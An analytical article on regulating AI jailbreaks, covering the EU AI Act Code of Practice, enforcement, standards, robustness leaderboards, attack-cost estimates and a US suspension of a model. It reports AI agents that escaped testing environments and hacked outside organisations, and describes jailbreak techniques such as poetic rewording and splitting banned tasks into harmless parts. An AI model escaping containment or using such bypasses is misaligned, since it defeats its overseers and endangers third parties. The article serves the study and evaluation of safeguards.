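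A successful attack by experts wouldn't automatically put a developer in breach. If testers found a universal jailbreak within hours, as they did for GPT-5.5, the developer could still argue that its other safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It would have to make that argument in its Model Report and revise the report if the jailbreak was discovered after release.

### Why the Code relies on the state of the art

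The chapter contains no success rate, and its recitals suggest why. They describe finding the most effective safety methods as a task that "remains an evolving challenge", and they call for a developer's effort to be proportionate to the risk. The Code often refers to the state of the art instead of giving a number.

Lawyers use that phrase for standards of varying strictness. German law, for instance, has three. The least strict covers the rules that most practitioners already accept, and the second is the more advanced "state of technology". The strictest, the "state of science and technology", can require whatever science considers necessary, even if nobody has managed to build it. The Federal Constitutional Court explained the distinction in a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. Under the strictest standard, the authorities may not license the plant if engineers can't yet provide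 the necessary protection.

The Code defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as the best available method at a given time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". That is more demanding than the ordinary meaning of "state of the art", which is the best practice generally available.

The Code applies this standard unevenly. Developers must test their safeguards with techniques that are at least state of the art, but the safeguards themselves must be "appropriate". Under the glossary, best practice counts as appropriate if it achieves the purpose, though a recital says that appropriate measures will often require the state of the art. A developer may therefore protect its model with an ordinary filter, provided it attacks that filter with the best methods known. This seems sensible, since good attacks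 will show whether an ordinary filter is enough.

Leaving out a number is reasonable because a success rate depends heavily on who is attacking and, as Karne's results showed, on how they word their requests. A single figure would also treat very different harms alike. A filter that lets through one request in a hundred might be adequate for crude phishing emails but alarming if each success delivered a usable method for making a pathogen. Figures can also go out of date quickly. A legal limit of 20% on successful attacks would have gone from ambitious to lax when Anthropic introduced its first Constitutional Classifiers.

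The main objection to the Code's approach is that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk. CSET points out that commercial interests could easily make developers less cautious, and that most companies had not defined their thresholds at all when the Code appeared. The Code at least makes them do so in advance, so they can't quietly relax a threshold just before a launch. They can still revise the framework that contains it, but they must record and explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office.

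Vague wording also makes a breach hard to establish. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Icaro Lab in Rome reported that harmful requests rewritten as poems succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models. They argued that leading models fell short of the Code. The Commission did not immediately comment on that claim when Bertuzzi asked.

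A standard based on what companies do can also be too low if all of them do too little. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats without working radios had missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a precaution it ought to take. The Code guards against this problem by defining the state of the art by research that goes beyond common practice. But the most advanced research on jailbreaks takes place largely inside the companies that the Code is meant to restrain, and they decide what to publish.

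The Code's lack of a pass mark for robustness is easier to defend than its lack of a common measure. The Code could have required every developer to report how many hours a skilled team needed to find a universal jailbreak, without setting a minimum. Instead, each company can describe robustness in its own terms, so outsiders who read only the summaries can't compare companies.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

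For the first year of these duties, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents, get access to models to test them, and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaking the Article 5 ban is more than twice as large. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds rules on how developers must provide access, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond before it is fined.

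The power to test could matter most for jailbreaks, because the office no longer has to rely on a developer's own account of how well its safeguards hold. However, the European Commission has said that informal technical discussions with developers are its first choice, and that this would not change in August.

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first official requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their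 models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. She did not single out jailbreaks, but the answers about evaluators and monitoring should reveal much about them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily,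 but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

No user had jailbroken these models to attack the victims, so the investigation concerns how developers contain their models and offers little evidence about how well refusals hold. It may still affect jailbreak testing, because there is a dispute over whether the AI Act applies before a model's release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents. The Commission can reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. Signatories of the Code have also promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, although a voluntary promise cannot extend the Act's scope. If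 the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have little control over how a developer tests its safeguards before release, and would have to judge the tests afterwards from the Model Report.

The AI Office is also fairly small for the work. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 200 staff, with 100 in that unit. Outside evaluators can make up some of the difference if they are competent and independent of the developers. The office held a workshop on how to ensure this and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

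### The late standards for Article 15

Article 15 needs technical detail even more than Article 55, because it covers thousands of companies, many of which have no security researchers. In slides for a webinar on the Act and cybersecurity, the EU AI Office (2025) listed resilience against adversarial attacks among the requirements for high-risk systems and described standards as tools for compliance. In May 2023, the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on ten subjects, including robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

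CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. Their committees depend on volunteers who must agree across countries and industries, and the field had few established methods to turn into standards. In October 2025, hoping to finish by the end of 2026, the two organisations adopted shortcuts, such as publishing a standard without a final formal vote if the earlier vote was favourable.

EU lawmakers decided not to make companies comply before they had the standards. The omnibus regulation, which also introduced the nudification ban, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The company with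 the CV-ranking tool could therefore launch it in November 2027 and stay outside Article 15 as long as it doesn't change the design significantly, but a tool that rarely changes will become less able to resist new attacks.

The omnibus regulation also adds a paragraph on cybersecurity to Article 42 of the AI Act. A high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions. The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software products, and it already contained a matching rule. Most of that law applies from December 2027. The new paragraph does not cover Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a company that relies on it would still have to show that its system copes with unusual inputs. Makers of medical devices can't use it because the Cyber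 Resilience Act excludes their products.

This saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but the Cyber Resilience Act deals largely with conventional software security. For example, it requires that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale and that manufacturers provide security updates. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the fault is gone, but there is no such line to correct when a model follows hidden text in a CV, and blocking one wording leaves others. The Act partly allows for this by letting a manufacturer use the shortcut only if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. However, the standards that were supposed to explain that level are missing.

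### What ETSI and NIST offer in the meantime

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, finished a security standard for AI first. It published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification in April 2025 and later turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is based on a voluntary British government code, and its thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Companies can follow it now, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

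Its requirements that apply to jailbreaks are general. Developers must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and must test their security before release, preferably with independent testers. They should also check that a model's outputs don't give users unintended influence over the system. The makers of the CV-ranking tool would find this a useful checklist. They would know to test for hidden instructions, but not which attacks to try or how many failures to tolerate.

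NIST, the US standards agency whose CAISI centre tested DeepSeek's models, has written about jailbreaks in much more detail, but its documents are purely advisory. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems and defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. It treats instructions hidden in a document or web page separately, because the attacker is not the user. By these definitions, the job applicant carried out an indirect prompt injection and the person asking about nerve agents used a jailbreak. The document describes defences at each stage from training to deployment, but warns that they have limits and don't guarantee protection.

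NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) recommends that organisations regularly check whether people can circumvent their safety measures. The closest American counterpart to the EU's Code is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, whose second draft NIST published in January 2025. It covers models that could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and advises developers to work out who might misuse a model, then measure how well their safeguards would stop them. Heron's developer could follow much of this advice to produce the evidence that the Code asks for. The developer would still have to decide how many hours its safeguards should resist manipulation, because neither ETSI nor NIST sets a figure.

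## Tests of how well safeguards hold

Testers already publish the kind of figure that the EU's Code, ETSI and NIST leave out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, estimates how much finding one would cost an attacker. Both figures depend heavily on the attackers and their methods, so a model that fully withstands one test can fail another within hours.

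### Hours of expert work

By December 2025, AISI's red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers they got were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Some systems took much longer to jailbreak than others. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made one leading model answer questions about biological misuse. Getting such answers from another model, released six months later, took the expert more than seven hours and required developing a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

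How well safeguards hold also depends on the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies said it took about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other prohibited content. Some companies have built extra monitoring for biology alone. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without hindering legitimate users. Anyone drafting a law about suicide or intimate images therefore can't assume that results for biological weapons apply there too.

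More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability test with how well the models resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences.

AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which is in the same range. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that AISI also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, then extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. As of late November, AISI's research blog listed no newer timing.

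These results don't show that safeguards weakened after 2025, because CNAS doesn't name the harm in the GPT-5.5 test and attackers had improved since AISI introduced its automated attack in February. Automation also makes expert hours a less useful measure, since a tester can reduce them by paying for more computing power when a program does much of the searching.

### Anthropic's 1,700 hours

Anthropic's result from January 2026 looks much better. CNAS reports that in 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers made 198,000 attempts against Constitutional Classifiers++ and found only narrower jailbreaks.

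If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady random rate, finding none in 1,700 hours implies, with 95% confidence, that the average search would take more than about 570 hours. But AISI got past Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, within hours. Both results can be right, because a jailbreak in the January test had to produce detailed answers to all eight target questions, whereas CNAS doesn't say that AISI's jailbreak was universal. Anthropic had probably also changed its classifiers for the new model. Most importantly, the calculation applies only to attackers like those in the test, and AISI introduced its new method the month after Anthropic published.

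Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. That is a weaker claim than saying it had found no universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak can work on many requests without giving anyone dangerous new abilities.

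Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to SecurityBrief UK, it measures how much capability a jailbreak adds to what public tools offer, how many offensive tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system for the whole industry, modelled on the scores that security professionals give to software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Severity ratings would stop people treating a trivial bypass as seriously as one that produces a weapons recipe. But they require more judgement than counting jailbreaks does, and a developer that rates its own jailbreaks has an interest in giving them low scores.

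### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Results from different companies are hard to compare when each company chooses its own attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, avoided this by running the same attacks against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

The team adapted 67 building blocks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, or variants. The team drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from combinations that tend to work in practice.

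The test included 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little innocent use, and the other half stated a harmful aim more openly.

Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each variant on eight requests per domain. Variants that worked on at least half of these were tried on 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of the new ones were tried on all 72 requests in the domain. The team counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. The first screen probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since a variant with a 75% success rate would pass it about 97% of the time.

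| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the red-teamer's variants worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The red-teamer hadn't tailored them to Grok, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

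Without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to only 15 of the 360 requests, even though the team tried each one ten times. On these requests, it would have met China's 95% pass mark for refusals.

Biology was again the best-defended domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models. Ten of the red-teamer's variants worked for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5, even though the newer model did no better in the other four domains. This suggests that Grok's developer, which FAR.AI's report now calls SpaceXAI, can strengthen the safeguards in a domain when it works on them.

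FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested. The technical report counts a jailbreak even if it works in only one domain, and no variant reached the threshold for biology on Grok 4.5.

Rohin Shah, who directs work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. His objection has merit, because Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker. But they cite recent research in which jailbroken models kept their capabilities, and AISI's experience was similar. An attacker would need only one useful jailbreak, even if many of the 231 expert-guided ones for Gemini were useless.

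### What the price includes

The team calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker can stop after finding one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of a search that ends with the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × duplication factor

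Suppose each attempt costs two cents. The attacker tries every variant eight times and drops those that work less than half the time. If one variant in ten survives and needs another 95 attempts to confirm that it is reliable, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per variant. If one variant in fifty is universal, the attacker can expect to make 875 attempts and spend $17.50 to find one.

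The duplication factor raises the estimate when the successful variants are close copies of one another. This is questionable because someone who draws variants at random will reach the first success just as soon, on average, whether or not the successes resemble each other. Similarity matters more to the defender, who may be able to block ten near-identical jailbreaks with one fix.

By this fuller method, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain and excluding biology. For Gemini the range is $307 to $581. An attacker who skipped the quick screen would pay several times more. The launch article's lowest price was $24, for cyberattacks on Grok, which rises to $206 under the fuller method. A law that set a minimum of "at least $500" would therefore also have to specify the formula, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions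 the team tried.

All these prices cover only the fees for using the model. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they don't include the value of the attacker's time. The formula also leaves out the risk that the provider bans the attacker's account.

### How the automatic graders erred

The team used another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade the several hundred thousand answers because there were too many for people to read. The model checked whether each answer complied with the request, whether it stayed on topic and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three checks.

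Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 automatically graded answers by hand, then did a second, blind check of those where they disagreed with the graders. After this, they agreed with the graders on 89% of the answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbroken and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. If the graders missed successes evenly across all variants, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of successes, so even a variant that worked every time could score 67%, below the 75% threshold. This makes the absence of universal biology jailbreaks less certain, although Grok's and Gemini's services also blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model could answer.

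Jailbreaks that the graders missed are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. The 600 answers included 200 from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the second look the human checkers counted none of those 200 as a jailbreak. But they didn't check answers from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the evidence for those two models is indirect.

### What finding nothing proves

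Suppose a share *p* of all variants would work on Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss every one of them is

(1 − *p*)^1000.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, *n* trials without a success give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the true rate. The earlier figure of 570 hours comes from the same rule. A test that finds nothing in 1,000 draws is therefore compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks in a space of 100 million variants.

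The true number may also be zero. The figure of 300,000 is rough because the team spread its draws evenly over 23 basic strategies instead of sampling all combinations equally. The calculation also leaves out the evidence from the red-teamer's 500 variants. Nearly half of them worked on Gemini and none worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the evidence that these two models are better defended than Gemini is much stronger than the evidence that either is secure.

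FAR.AI also uses the rule of three to estimate the cost of an attack, and reports 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. That claim is too strong, because the calculation sets a minimum only for the average cost. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one that did. FAR.AI gives the same figure for every model and domain in which it found no universal jailbreak, so the figure can't be used to compare how hard Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are to break.

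A more serious limit is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It excluded adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's behavior, and it names AISI's February method as an example. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but a separate search for every variant would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

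In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. FAR.AI tested the model that summer and found none with either kind of search. OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreak in between, but a regulator who had seen only FAR.AI's result might have concluded that GPT-5.5 had never had such a weakness.

Test results can also differ because the tests measure different layers of protection. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better training, so the 59% probably measures the model without its surrounding classifiers. FAR.AI's attacks had to get past both the model and the classifiers.

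Cisco's *proprietary problems* tests 15 models against single prompts and against attacks that continue over several turns. Single prompts succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and longer attacks 11%, while the rates for GPT-5.4 were 3% and 25%. For Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok, the success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher for the longer attacks. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single prompts, so no fixed correction can convert one score into the other. Turning on a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a request before answering, was associated with a drop of almost 45 percentage points in the success rate for the same version of Grok. FAR.AI tested Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings, so customers who choose a cheaper setting may get weaker protection than FAR.AI's results suggest.

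### Results for newer models

FAR.AI promised to add new models to its leaderboard as companies release them. The July results are a poor guide to the models on sale in December, because developers have since released successors to all four.

Grok has apparently improved. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives Grok 4.7 a security score of 93.31, behind only two Claude models, the higher of which scores 98. F5 sells security products and uses its own method, so its ranking doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test. Still, the ranking is a good reason not to call Grok the weakest major model based on a test from July.

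Gray Swan, a company that organises public red-teaming contests, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. When the request is about chemical weapons, the chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because one successful attempt doesn't show that the same jailbreak would work on three quarters of all requests.

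### The Minimal Standard as a legal floor

FAR.AI has turned its test into a proposed requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that "no known or readily discoverable instance of these jailbreaks can reliably elicit operational compliance". The jailbreaks are those in FAR.AI's collection, and the standard covers only cyberattacks and weapons that could cause mass casualties.

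According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails the standard lacks defences that competitors already use, though a model that meets it may still be insecure. A developer whose model fails can therefore hardly argue that the task is impossible. It is in a worse position than the tugboat owners who had no radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, because some of its largest competitors already have these defences.

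There is also a good argument for holding every developer to the same minimum standard. If Fable 5 refuses to help a terrorist but Grok agrees to help, Anthropic's spending on safeguards has done little to protect the public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that security depends on the weakest models an attacker can reach, and suggests that governments start by making the standard a condition of public contracts. That would be easier than a general ban, because a ministry can decline to buy a product without proving that it is illegal.

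The text would need to be more precise to work as law. "Readily discoverable" could mean that a tester finds a jailbreak within 1,000 random draws, or within 10,000, and those two tests would give different results. "Reliably" is just as vague. FAR.AI's 75% threshold is convenient for a leaderboard, but it would exclude a jailbreak that gets a model to answer 70% of questions about nerve agents. A regulator would have to set both the number of draws and the threshold, and could reasonably choose a lower threshold for the worst weapons.

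A company is entitled to know what the law requires, but if the regulator publishes the exact attacks, developers can train their models to recognise only those. FAR.AI publishes a redacted report and gives the full version to developers, governments and established researchers on request. A regulator could publish the types of attack and the pass mark, then draw fresh variants for each test from more than 100 million possible combinations.

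Unlike China's standard, this one doesn't limit false refusals, so a service could pass the chemical part by blocking every question about chemistry. FAR.AI's tests don't show how often the best-defended models refuse harmless questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces an index that provides some of this information. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of common adversarial techniques, and scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. A legal minimum would also need to cover whether models answer harmless requests.

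With those changes, failing the standard could be good grounds for a regulator to presume that a model's safeguards are inadequate, and to require the developer to prove otherwise or correct the problem. Passing should not give the developer immunity, because a fixed set of attacks is the easiest to defend against. The law would also have to name a dated version of the standard, so that a private organisation could not change companies' legal duties by revising its list, and provide for regular updates.

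### Measuring the drop under attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, takes a different approach and compares each model with itself. The consortium's draft benchmark, described by Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, first measures how often a model gives a safe response to ordinary harmful requests. Testers then apply publicly known jailbreaks to the requests and measure again with the same graders. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

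Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attacks − safe-response rate under attack

A model whose safety score falls from 99% to 85% under attack has a gap of 14 percentage points. The gap isolates the effect of the attacks, which a single score can't do, but it is misleading on its own. A model that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5 points, yet it gives harmful answers far more often, both with and without attacks. A rule that capped the gap would favour the second model unless it also set a minimum score under attack.

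MLCommons covers many more harms than FAR.AI, including violent crime, hate, invasions of privacy and sexual content. It set its graders to avoid passing harmful answers as safe, even if that meant some false alarms, whereas FAR.AI's graders rarely raised a false alarm but missed many jailbreaks. FAR.AI's bias is fairer to the company when a test could lead to a fine, but MLCommons' is safer when a company is checking its own product before release.

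The October 2025 version of the benchmark was not ready for use in law. Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models and did not name them in the results, so a buyer couldn't use the scores to choose between products. They also took the prompts from a practice set that developers can use while building their models, so a good score might partly reflect familiarity with the prompts. They planned a full version for early 2026.

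### Why no filter can be complete

Goel and colleagues quote a draft international standard from ISO and IEC stating that nobody can prevent jailbreaks entirely, though developers can make them rarer and less harmful. According to CNAS, jailbreaks remain possible because models learn only a rough boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, which always leaves gaps for attackers to find.

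Two papers from 2023 make the argument more precise. Wolf and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a blend of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training reduces the weight of the bad one, α, but doesn't bring it to zero. Each sentence of a prompt can shift the balance, because the model continues in whichever style fits the text so far. If every sentence is *r* times as likely to come from the bad generator as from the good one, then after *n* sentences the odds of bad behaviour are roughly

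(α / (1 − α)) × *r*^*n*.

Suppose a model starts with a one-in-a-million chance of behaving badly, and each sentence in an attacker's prompt doubles the odds. Twenty sentences would then make bad behaviour about as likely as good, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If the developer trains the model until the starting chance is a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only ten more sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts will bring it out, provided they can be long enough.

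The proof assumes that the model behaves like such a blend, that the two parts differ enough for a prompt to favour one of them, and that the provider accepts prompts of the necessary length. It shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and finding it could take an attacker years. It also covers only the model, so a separate classifier may still block the answer, and no prompt can extract a fact the model never learned.

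Glukhov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* that a user can get past a filter by splitting a prohibited task into parts that are each permissible. For example, a customer of the bookshop chatbot, which must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel, could ask which characters were in Vienna in chapter three, which of them is left-handed, and which one inherits the house. Other customers ask the same questions for good reasons, and no single answer is a spoiler, but together the answers point to the colonel. A filter that checks each answer separately has nothing to block, and if the shop blocks all such questions, the chatbot can no longer discuss the book.

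This works only if the task divides into harmless parts and the user knows how to divide it and combine the answers. Someone who can do that for the production of a pathogen already has considerable expertise, so the method would be less useful to the novices whom developers worry about most. It also depends on the filter failing to connect the parts. A provider that examines a user's whole history is more likely to connect them, and OpenAI reports that it improved its safeguards' handling of context across conversations for Astra. The user can respond by spreading the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

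Both arguments apply to models that people still want to use, so neither rules out a filter that blocks everything, which would stop all harmful output but make the model useless. Neither argument limits how hard a developer can make an attack, so both are compatible with AISI's figures of ten minutes and seven hours.

Even a temporary defence can be valuable. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with any given capability falls quickly, so developers with weaker safeguards or none eventually build models with dangerous abilities. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay misuse, which gives software companies, for example, time to use those models to find and repair flaws in their products before criminals get the same help.

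## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the model down for everyone. An official told the news site Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

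### From release to restoration

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable's safeguards had failed completely, anyone with an account could have used the same abilities.

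Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, AISI and private testers attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

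On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so its warning was hard to dismiss as a competitor's complaint. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

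Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. It affected people defending computer networks at international partners too, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

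Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about how well it refused harmful requests.

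Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners in the US and abroad.

### Two accounts of one bypass

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House "AI czar", gave the government's account the day after the shutdown. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either. Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes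 his more serious charges, that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety.

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested the claim more thoroughly and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

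Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the questions that people defending software normally ask. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026), a report for Fortune, takes its title from the three words at the centre of the technique. According to Techzine's *Fix this code*, Moussouris says that she was the only outside expert to review the Amazon report and that no jailbreak took place.

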